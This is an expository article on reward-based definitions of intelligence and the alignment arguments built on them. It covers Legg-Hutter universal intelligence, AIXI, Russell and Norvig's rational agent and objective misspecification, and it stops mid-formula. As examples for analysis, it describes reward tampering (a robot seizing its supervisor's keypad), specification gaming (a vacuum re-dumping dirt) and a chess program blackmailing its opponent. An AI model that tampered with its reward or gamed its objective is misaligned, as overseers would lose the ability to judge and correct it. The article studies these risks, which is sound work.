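# Reward-based definitions of intelligence and the alignment arguments that rest on them

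## Agents, environments, rewards and goals

A reward-based definition of intelligence rates an agent by how well it can raise a score that comes from outside it. The best-known definition, from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), measures a machine by the total reward it can expect to collect over a vast range of possible environments. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, uses a related idea, a "performance measure" that the designer uses to judge the results of the agent's actions.

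These definitions also matter because AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend, relies on them. Several of the field's best-known warnings are arguments that a reward-maximising agent would cause trouble. Real systems may not be agents of that kind, so it helps to know which steps in each argument depend on the assumption that they are. Identifying those steps requires defining a few terms, of which "goal" needs the most care.

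### The loop of action, observation and reward

The agent is whatever makes the choices, and the environment is everything it interacts with. In Legg and Hutter's version, the two take turns. The environment sends a perception, which consists of an observation (what the agent sees) and a reward (a number between 0 and 1). The agent then takes an action, and the environment sends the next perception. The record of these exchanges is the history, $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \dots$ A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives a probability to each possible next action, given the history so far. The framework allows anything to compute the policy, including a program or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

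Their example is a guessing game. Each round, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many heads will show before the coins settle. A correct guess wins both coins, so the reward is either a dollar or nothing. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, a policy that keeps count of past tosses can do better.

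Legg and Hutter wanted to compare all kinds of machines, so they needed a way to convey a task to whatever was being tested. Building the goal in would limit each agent to a single goal, and explaining it in words would require a command of language that even a dog or a cat lacks. They therefore used reward, as animal trainers do. A separate channel gives the agent a number for how good its present situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. They write that "in a sense its goal is fixed," though the tester can attach the reward to anything. They grant that a machine might be intelligent without having any objective, but set that possibility aside because nobody could observe or use such intelligence. Reward entered this definition to solve a measurement problem, not because anyone had examined capable machines and found that reward drives them.

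### The keypad robot

Take a cleaning robot whose supervisor stands by with a keypad. After every step the supervisor looks at the floor and enters 1 if satisfied and 0 if not, and the keypad passes the number to the robot as its reward. The observations are camera pictures; the actions are things like driving, vacuuming and emptying the bin. While the robot cleans it earns 0.8 per step on average, because the supervisor is satisfied about four times in five. The robot has another course open to it, which is to seize the keypad. That takes two steps, both without reward, and from then on the robot enters its own 1 after every step. (The figures are invented, and easy to add up on purpose.)

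Adding them up takes a convention. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward), define the return as some function of the sequence of rewards. In the simplest case it is the plain sum up to a last step. Ten steps of cleaning then have an expected return of 8. If the work never ends, the plain sum grows without limit, and the usual remedy is to shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

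$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps ahead and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps ahead. Cleaning forever, at 0.8 per step, is worth $0.8/(1-0.95) = 16$. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) interprets the discount factor as an assumption that the interaction ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. A robot with $\gamma = 0.95$ in effect plans for about 20 steps.

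Which of two agents earns more reward can depend on the time span. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with an agent that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36. After 1,000 cycles, the explorer leads by about 936 to 900. The expected return of a policy is its value, and "the best policy" is undefined without a specified period and discount.

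So far the agent's choice may depend on the entire history, but much of the theory uses a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ with reward $r$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that once the present state and action are known, knowing the earlier past doesn't improve the prediction. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. For the keypad robot, the state must record who holds the keypad as well as the condition of the floor, because the same dirty floor brings a reward of 0 when the supervisor has the keypad and 1 when the robot does. If the agent sees only part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, and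 the agent has to act on its beliefs about the rest.

Decision theory has its own account of choosing well, and it needs no signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the standard version. A utility function $u$ assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

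$$EU = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when an agent's preferences over lotteries can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must not run in a circle. If it ranks three lotteries, some mixture of the best and the worst must be as good to it as the middle one. Mixing the same third lottery into two options, in the same proportion, must not change which option it prefers. If these conditions hold, a utility function represents the agent's preferences, and it is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Philosophers disagree about whether the function measures something real, such as strength of desire, or is only a convenient summary of preferences.

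Murphy notes that maximising expected total reward is one instance of maximising expected utility, with the return as the utility. Expressing utility maximisation as reward maximisation is less simple, since a utility function can rank outcomes that aren't reflected in any reward channel.

### Four things people call the goal

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes the word "goal" as leading "a conflicted life" within reinforcement learning. Researchers use it both for maximising return and for simple accomplishments such as grasping a spoon. Alignment arguments need a finer division, because "goal" can refer to the reward signal, the reward function, a utility function over outcomes, or whatever a trained system actually pursues.

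The reward signal is the number that arrives, the 0 or 1 from the keypad. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put an agent that maximises this number beside an agent that maximises utility. Write $P$ for the agent's own probabilities, $s$ for the state an action leads to and $r$ for the reward the agent then observes. The two agents score an action $a$ as follows:

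$$\text{reward maximiser: } \sum_{s}\sum_{r} r\,P(r \mid s)\,P(s \mid a) \qquad\qquad \text{utility agent: } \sum_{s} u(s)\,P(s \mid a)$$

The reward $r$ does not appear in the utility agent's formula. Everitt and Hutter's example is chess, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The utility agent tries to reach a winning position on the board, while the reward maximiser tries to get a sensor reading of 1, which it can do equally well by tampering with the sensor or by checkmate. This shortcut is usually called wireheading; Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call it reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

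The reward function is the rule that determines the reward signal from what happens, but usage varies. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that some texts treat the function and the signal as identical, while in others the signal carries limited and perhaps distorted information about a "true" reward function. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), the reward function expresses the agent's preferences and is applied to its actions and observations. The environment therefore need not send a designated reward signal, though an observation may contain one.

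The keypad robot shows why the difference matters. Its designers intended the rule "1 if the supervisor finds the floor clean", but the hardware carries out the rule "whatever number someone keys in". In Everitt and Hutter's notation, a principal, here the supervisor, judges the state $s$ and emits an inner reward $\check{r} = u^*(s)$, where $u^*$ is the true utility function. The agent observes only $r = d_s(\check{r})$, where $d_s$ stands for anything that has happened to the channel. As long as the supervisor holds the keypad, $r$ and $\check{r}$ are equal and nobody has reason to distinguish the two rules. Once the robot holds it, $r$ is 1 whatever $\check{r}$ would have been.

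A utility function over outcomes scores those outcomes directly, without a reward channel. A keypad robot with such a function would assign high numbers to clean floors and compare its options by how clean it expects each to leave the floors. It would not value the keypad for its own sake. However, someone has to write the function in terms that fit the robot's internal picture of the world. Everitt and Hutter think this may be very hard for vague aims ("make humans happy") or when that picture sits inside a neural network. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, reward and utility also differ in time scale, since reward reflects the system at one moment while utility can depend on an agent's full history.

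It also matters whose utility is meant. The supervisor has preferences about the floor whether or not the robot has any, so *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) considers two separate settings, one in which goals are the agent's own desires and one in which they are the designer's. In either setting, the reward numbers alone establish little. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing until it is tied to a preference among ways of behaving. They compare reward to syntax and the preference to meaning.

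### What reward does in training

The fourth sense of "goal" concerns systems that have come out of training, so it helps to see what the training does. A learning algorithm adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a network, the many numbers that fix its behaviour, so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. With a language model the policy is the model itself, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The score $r(x,y)$ may come from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic check, such as running the code or comparing the answer with a known one (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) regards these as complements, since automatic checks work only where someone can verify the output objectively, and usually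 capture a narrow notion of quality. The basic update, in the form that *Sparsity Curse* (2026) gives, follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward. In words: sample a response, find the small change to the parameters that would make that response likelier, and make the change in proportion to the reward. A response that scores 1 gets a push and a response that scores 0 gets none. In practice developers often subtract a baseline, so that poor responses become less likely.

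In that formula, $r$ multiplies the update. The model's input is the prompt $x$, and the reward goes to the training algorithm. The agent in Legg and Hutter's loop perceives its reward at every turn, but a language model trained this way does not have to perceive it at all. Using the word "reward" for both causes a good deal of confusion.

The reward alone does not tell us what the trained system will pursue. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a circuit that makes a robot more likely to grab trash when trash is near. If grabbing trash brings reward, training strengthens the circuit. It would equally strengthen a circuit that aimed at reward and produced trash-grabbing as a means to it, or one that served an unrelated long-term aim and produced the rewarded action for the time being. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) concludes that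 reward is not well understood as a kind of utility function, because its effect is to shape habits of computation in a network. De Font-Reaulx's *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) makes the point by distinguishing two roles, supplying the update signal and being the target of optimisation. The standard theory assigns both roles to one quantity, but they can belong to different ones.

Behaviour in training does not establish which goal a model has either. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that a model trying to satisfy its grader and a model pursuing the intended objective act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They cite a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right, although its designers had rewarded it for collecting a coin. It is also uncertain whether language models have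 any goals beyond generating plausible text. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, which describes AI assistants as characters that a model learned to simulate, leaves open whether later training gives models such goals.

### A test for dependence

The reward framing is the assumption that an agent's goal is to maximise a signal it receives from outside. An argument depends on the reward framing if one of its premises would be false or unsupported without this assumption.

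A premise can be false, or it can merely lack support. An argument about the keypad robot might assume that, by the robot's own standard, a 1 from a seized keypad is as good as a 1 from a satisfied supervisor. This premise is true by definition if the robot maximises the signal, and false if the robot has a utility function over floors. If the robot is a trained network whose goal nobody has established, the premise might be true, but training it with reward does not show that it is, so the argument would need evidence about that network. Failing the test does not refute an argument's conclusion, because different premises may support the same conclusion.

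Five alignment arguments need testing. The first is that designers will specify the wrong objective. The second and third are that a capable agent will take control of its reward signal and that it will act to preserve itself. The fourth, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will seek some of the same means, such as survival and resources. The fifth is that optimal behaviour tends towards gaining power.

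## The Legg–Hutter measure of universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter began with ten similar definitions of human intelligence from psychologists, including Alfred Binet's "faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances" and Robert Sternberg's description of intelligence as skill in "achieving whatever it is you want to attain". All ten describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. They tie intelligence to success, which implies a goal, but they don't specify the goal. Their emphasis on learning also implies that the individual doesn't know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features into a working definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

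They deliberately left reasoning, planning and memory out of that sentence, because they regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whichever ones a particular machine has.

### From the sentence to a formula

The reward channel supplies the "goals". The agent always aims to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. An "environment" here is therefore a world plus a task, so two environments can have the same physics and differ only in what they reward.

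Legg and Hutter draw on animal research to identify a drawback of conveying the task by reward. When reward is the only instruction, a test confounds the ability to solve the task with the ability to work out what the task is. A rat that fails a maze may be bad at mazes, or it may not have learned that completing the maze earns a reward.

Next comes "ability to achieve". A discount factor imposes a horizon, and for every horizon some task needs a longer one: looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe and not for chess. Legg and Hutter wanted one definition without an adjustable parameter, so they put the restriction on the environments. They admit only those whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is then simply the reward it can expect to collect:

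$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\Big) \le 1$$

Legg and Hutter took the "wide range" to be the largest class they thought reasonable, which was every such environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These environments can involve chance, because a program can state that a fair coin has probability one half of landing heads even though it can't predict the toss. Admitting all probability distributions would have included environments with no finite description and little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter also point out that no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense, so the restriction seems to exclude little that matters.

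Infinitely many environments remain, so a plain average over them is impossible and some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong. If preferring the simple rule is part of being intelligent, the measure should reward agents for it on average.

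Greater intelligence leads to greater success only on average, as another of Legg and Hutter's examples shows. A questioner points to \$10 notes one at a time and asks "Yes or no?", and the player gets the note by saying yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who does so. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter call that dumb luck, and want to credit choices that should be expected to succeed given what the player knows.

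To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string $x$:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and $U$, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The complexity of an environment, $K(\mu)$, is the length of its shortest description. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a trillion random digits have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. A complex environment can still be very easy, for example if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

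Each bit has two possible values, so each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. That completes the formula for the universal intelligence of an agent:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

### What different agents score

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with $K=2$ and a complex one with $K=5$. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one. Agent B earns 0.5 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented too.)

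$$\Upsilon(A) = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{32}(0.1) \approx 0.228 \qquad \Upsilon(B) = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{32}(0.9) \approx 0.153$$

A scores well above B, although B collects more reward in total (1.4 against 1.0). Even perfect performance in the complex environment adds at most 1/32 to an agent's score.

This is why Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very crude learner. Chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue does nothing useful in other environments. The crude learner keeps a table of which actions brought reward after which observations. It takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, so it learns a little in almost every environment. A learner that remembers two steps instead of one ranks higher, and one that also plans two steps ahead ranks higher still. They illustrate planning with a playground slide. Resting at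 the bottom brings a small reward at once. Climbing brings nothing, but sliding down on the next step brings about five times what two steps of resting would, so only the learner that plans ahead climbs on purpose. Legg and Hutter are less sure where people would rank. They allow that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

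Two objections concern the sum itself. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) notes that adding up weighted scores assumes that performance in different environments can be compared on one scale. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these particular weights. The choice of weights affects the ranking, since B would beat A if the weights were equal.

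### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter introduced AIXI, an ideal agent for unknown environments, in 2000, before the measure existed. The measure is derived from a ranking of agents that Hutter built around AIXI, so AIXI has the highest score by construction.

It works as follows. AIXI begins by treating every computable environment $\nu$ as a hypothesis, with initial weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. After each observation and reward it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so that hypotheses which predicted badly lose ground. It then works out how much future reward each possible policy would bring under the weighted mixture of all the hypotheses, and follows the best policy:

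$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} w_\nu(h)\, V_\nu^\pi(h), \qquad w_\nu(h) \propto 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(h)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $\nu(h)$ is the probability that hypothesis $\nu$ assigns to what the agent has perceived, and $V_\nu^\pi(h)$ is the reward still to come. Before anything has happened, AIXI maximises $\Upsilon$ itself. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) presents the calculation as alternating steps of choosing the best next action and averaging over what might follow, up to the end of the agent's life.

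No computer can run AIXI, because $K$ is incomputable, and searching through possible futures would take far too much computation even if it weren't. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, explains the limited sense in which AIXI is optimal. No agent gets more reward on average under these weights, though others can get more in particular environments. AIXI also needs no separate drive to explore, because it seeks knowledge only when doing so would increase its expected later reward.

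Reward enters the formula only through the term $V$. The weights don't depend on reward, so a pure predictor could use the same ones. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses this separation to replace the sum of rewards with more general utility functions.

### Competence and motivation

Suppose the two-environment example has a third agent, C, which understands both environments well enough to predict everything that happens in them. C chooses its actions without regard to reward and earns 0.1 in each environment. Its score is about 0.028, an eighth of A's, even if A understands far less. The measure combines competence with one particular motivation, the pursuit of reward, so an agent with competence alone scores low.

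A more extreme case comes from Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They describe AIXI's "twin sister", which has the same powers of prediction and planning and uses them to collect as little reward as possible. The twin gets the lowest score there is. Yet scoring that low is just as hard as scoring at the top, since swapping each reward $r$ for $1-r$ turns one agent's problem into the other's. (A student who gets every answer wrong on a long true-or-false exam must know the material.)

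Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a theorem. They let rewards run from −1 to 1 and gave every agent a dual, which acts as the original would if all its rewards had the opposite sign. Environments also have duals, and if the reference machine assigns each environment and its dual the same complexity, the dual agent's score is the negative of the original's. An agent that ignores reward behaves the same when the signs are flipped, so it is its own dual, and its score must be 0 however much it knows. Alexander and Hutter also consider using the absolute value of the score, which would give AIXI and its reward-minimising dual the same score but leave the indifferent agent at 0.

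Whether this is a fault depends on what the measure is for. When discussing animals, Legg and Hutter warn that a test may reflect its designers' motives. A cat that doesn't want the treat will look stupid. But for machines they defend a functional view. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. John Searle's "Chinese room" gives the right answers in Chinese without, Searle argues, understanding any of it. Legg and Hutter reply that an agent with a very high $\Upsilon$ succeeds in a huge range of environments, and that they don't care how it does so. For them, understanding matters to the extent that it affects performance in some environment, and the same goes for consciousness and emotion. By that standard, the measure is right to give C no credit for knowledge it doesn't use.

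If an agent's inner workings make no difference to its score, as that reply holds, then nobody can infer them from the score. This matters for alignment because a high $\Upsilon$ shows that an agent gets a lot of reward in many environments but, like good behaviour in training, is compatible with more than one goal. Although AIXI maximises reward by definition, a trained system with a high score may or may not do so.

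### Who controls the reward

Critics objected that nothing in the real universe guarantees that an agent's total reward stays below 1. Legg and Hutter concede that, strictly speaking, the universe does not define rewards for particular agents. Reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and in people this interpretation happens internally, as when touching something hot causes pain, so perhaps reward belongs inside the agent.

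Legg and Hutter acknowledge that if the agent had complete control over its rewards, "our framework would become meaningless", because the perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward forever. They suggest taking drugs as the human analogy. They say it would be more accurate to add a third part, a goal system distinct from both agent and environment, which would judge how things stand in the environment and issue the rewards. For their purposes, they found it sufficient to treat the goal system as part of the environment.

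This does no harm in a simulated test, since the programmer can write an environment in which no action touches the reward. But the keypad robot's goal system is a supervisor with a keypad that the robot can reach. $V$ includes all reward, however the robot gets it, so over a long enough run a robot that seizes the keypad and raises its reward from 0.8 to 1 per step has a higher value than one that keeps cleaning. The measure therefore counts seizing the keypad as competence, although the supervisor would call it a malfunction, and the wireheading argument starts from this discrepancy. Treating the goal system as a separate part would describe the situation better but wouldn't solve the problem, because the robot could still reach it.

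### The choice of reference machine

Every number so far depends on $U$, because a string that has a short program on one universal machine may need a longer one on another. But any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to $K$, whatever the string. Given this limit, Legg and Hutter expected that changing from one simple machine to another would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, though they admitted that the relative intelligence of agents can change and that nobody had found an elegant solution.

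But a ten-bit difference in $K$ changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. In the worked example, A scores higher than B only if the simple environment is more than one bit simpler than the complex one. On a machine that swapped the two complexities, B would score about 0.241 and A about 0.053.

The choice of machine hardly matters for prediction in the long run. Leike and Hutter note that a predictor using these weights makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence, and that changing the machine alters this limit only by a constant. The predictor recovers from a poor start because it sees what came next even when its guess was bad. An agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it chose, and Leike and Hutter prove that a bad choice of machine can ruin AIXI's performance.

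"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls its main construction the dogmatic prior. It starts with any computable policy $\pi$, even a mediocre one, and an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows $\pi$ but pays 0 forever once the agent departs from it ("hell"). The reference machine is then chosen to give this environment most of the weight, say 95%, leaving about 5% for everything else. While AIXI follows $\pi$, the hell environment and the normal ones predict the same observations, so AIXI never gets evidence against hell. Departing from $\pi$ would bring nothing if hell is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so its expected value is at most about 0.048. AIXI therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as the expected value of doing so is above 0.05. In one example, $\pi$ correctly predicts only every third bit of a sequence, and AIXI, by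 following it, does worse than random guessing.

An AIXI built on one reference machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum under a measure built on another. The measure can also give nearly all its weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Legg and Hutter cited strong optimality results for AIXI in 2007, but in 2015 Leike and Hutter concluded that no optimality result remained that was both nontrivial and independent of the chosen machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how AIXI can fail to become optimal.

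These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say we should regard them as unnatural, though nobody has a satisfactory test of naturalness. Markus Müller tried to find one by weighting universal machines according to how easily they simulate each other, but the equilibrium his method requires doesn't exist. Requiring short translators doesn't work either. With the figures above, the dogmatic machine needs only about five extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, and someone still has to choose the machine on which to measure the translators' length.

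Another response is to accept the dependence on the reference machine. Alexander and Hutter suggest that it may be desirable, since on a machine where chess environments have the shortest programs, the formula measures chess intelligence. A later theorem strengthens this view. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) proved that, under weak technical conditions, any weighted average of performance across environments equals performance in a single environment, up to a constant factor. That single environment is like a lottery that picks one of the original environments at the start, with odds set by the weights. Formally, then, "a wide range of environments" is one very large task, and the choice of reference machine determines which task it is.

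The newest proposal, *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), openly gives up neutrality by using a language model as the reference machine. It does so for the C-test, a relative of the Legg–Hutter measure that asks for the continuation of a sequence. A "program" is now a prompt. Its complexity is the number of bits corresponding to how improbable the model finds the prompt, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model goes through in running it. "The kings and queens of England" has low complexity because the model already knows the list. With a reference model of only 14 billion parameters, the computed difficulty of the questions had a rank correlation of −0.79 with the performance of twelve language models, a much stronger result than anyone has obtained with $\Upsilon$ itself. But the measure now depends on human culture, and Legg and Hutter wanted one that favoured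 no culture or species. The C-test also covers only prediction, with no actions and no reward.

### How Google DeepMind uses the score

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score to give some formal basis to their discussion of what might follow human-level AI. They place three kinds of AI on one continuum. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain. "Universal AI", meaning AIXI, is at the far end, which increasingly powerful systems could approach but never reach. Genewein and colleagues argue that exact thresholds are unnecessary because the score is continuous.

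They add that their use of the score "is not literal", and the rest of the report confirms this. To show how capable an ASI must be, they compare it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time. Legg and Hutter had rejected such comparisons with people in 2007, when they chose an absolute scale over IQ, which ranks a person against a population. The later report doesn't assign a value of $\Upsilon$ to a person or to any existing system. It takes from the formula an idea of where testing on ever larger classes of tasks eventually leads.

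Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a gap between AIXI and practical systems. They argue that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a model architecture together with its training method. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data, and the trained model might do better on a narrow set of benchmarks. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest restricting the measure to tasks of human interest, but warn that many of AIXI's guarantees would no longer hold under a strict restriction. They also grant that the choice of reference machine, which theorists often treat as irrelevant in the limit, may matter in practice.

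Their definition of ASI does not refer to reward. A system could outperform ten thousand experts while pursuing reward, some other goal, or no real goal at all. An argument that applies a property of AIXI to ASI, such as its interest in the reward channel, must therefore also assume that systems approaching AIXI's breadth of competence come to share its goal. The continuum orders systems by how much reward they can earn, which does not support that assumption.

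## The rational agent of the AI textbooks

Students of AI usually learn a different definition first, in which the agent need not receive any reward. Russell and Norvig (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected performance, given whatever percepts it has received and its built-in knowledge. The designer's performance measure evaluates the sequence of states the environment goes through.

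Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The robot perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. If the square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt, and otherwise it moves to the other square. Suppose the measure awards one point per clean square per step over 1,000 steps. The robot knows the layout but not where the dirt is, and clean squares stay clean. No agent can expect to do better under these conditions, so the robot is rational. If the measure also deducts a point for every move, the same robot is irrational, because once both squares are clean it keeps moving between them, earning one point a step when it could earn two by standing still.

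### Where the score is kept

The vacuum cleaner in this example has no sensor for its score, and the score doesn't appear in its rule. Russell and Norvig place the performance measure, at least initially, in the mind of the designer or the user, and they note that an agent may do the right thing without representing the measure. In Legg and Hutter's framework, by contrast, the agent receives a reward with every observation.

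*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from the textbook's third edition, explains why the measure applies to states of the environment rather than of the agent. If an agent were judged by its own opinion of its success, it could become perfectly rational by deluding itself. People do something similar when they fail to win a Nobel Prize and decide they never wanted one. If the keypad robot seizes the keypad and stops cleaning, its score on a measure of clean floors drops as dirt builds up, regardless of its reward signal.

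Sutton and Barto do use a reward signal, but they guard against this problem by where they draw the agent's boundary. They count anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of the environment, so the boundary may run inside the robot's own body. They always put the computation of reward outside the boundary, even if the circuit that does it is inside the machine, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. This is a rule for building models, and a keypad within the robot's reach violates it.

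A performance measure avoids the problem of an agent seizing its reward signal, but the designer can still choose the wrong measure. A vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift can maximize its score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. This is specification gaming, because the robot never touches a reward mechanism. Russell and Norvig advise designers to measure what they want in the environment, such as clean squares, instead of how they think the agent should behave. Even then, designers have to remember to include penalties for noise and electricity use.

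### The misspecification argument

Russell and Norvig call the usual arrangement the standard model, in which people supply an objective and the machine optimises it. Control theory does the same with cost functions, statistics with loss functions and economics with utilities. The misspecification argument, which has four premises, is that this arrangement will do more damage as machines become more capable.

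One assumption is that the objective stays fixed while the machine is working. This is usually false in a laboratory or simulator, because the designers can reset the system, correct the objective and try again. Russell and Norvig expect that remedy to fail for capable systems in the real world, where a wrong objective has consequences before anyone corrects it.

The argument also assumes that the machine pursues the objective people wrote down. An agent defined as a maximiser of that objective necessarily does so, but a trained network may pursue something else, like the agent that ran to the right instead of going for the coin.

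The objective must also be incomplete, and the example of a self-driving car shows why that is likely. Every trip carries some risk, so a car with a strict goal of arriving safely would stay in the garage. Someone has to decide how much risk a trip is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers and how gently it should brake, and it is hard to settle all this in advance.

Lastly, the machine must optimise strongly enough to find the gaps in its objective. Winning is a good objective for an ordinary chess program, but Russell and Norvig imagine one that can reason beyond the board and might blackmail its opponent or bribe the audience to make rustling noises while the opponent is thinking.

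None of these premises requires the agent to receive a signal. A robot with a utility function over floors meets all four if its designers left something out of the function. The misspecification argument therefore doesn't depend on the reward framing, though it still assumes that the machine maximises what people specified.

### How much harm an incomplete objective can do

Leaving something a person values out of an AI's objective is not always disastrous, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when it is. In the paper's model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A robot receives a proxy utility function that covers only some of the attributes, and it keeps increasing the value of that function, approaching the highest value it can reach.

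Their example is a service that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each, the other two start at 7 each, and none can fall below 0 (the starting values are invented). Utility starts at 16. If the robot shifts resources evenly, utility rises at first and reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy can still go up, so the robot continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at 0. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

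As long as an attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum, the robot can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum.

In the example the damage stops at 14.1 because an attribute can't fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions for unlimited damage. Write $C(s) \le 0$ for the resource limit on a state $s$, and $U(s)$ for the person's utility. The main condition is that the set

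$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

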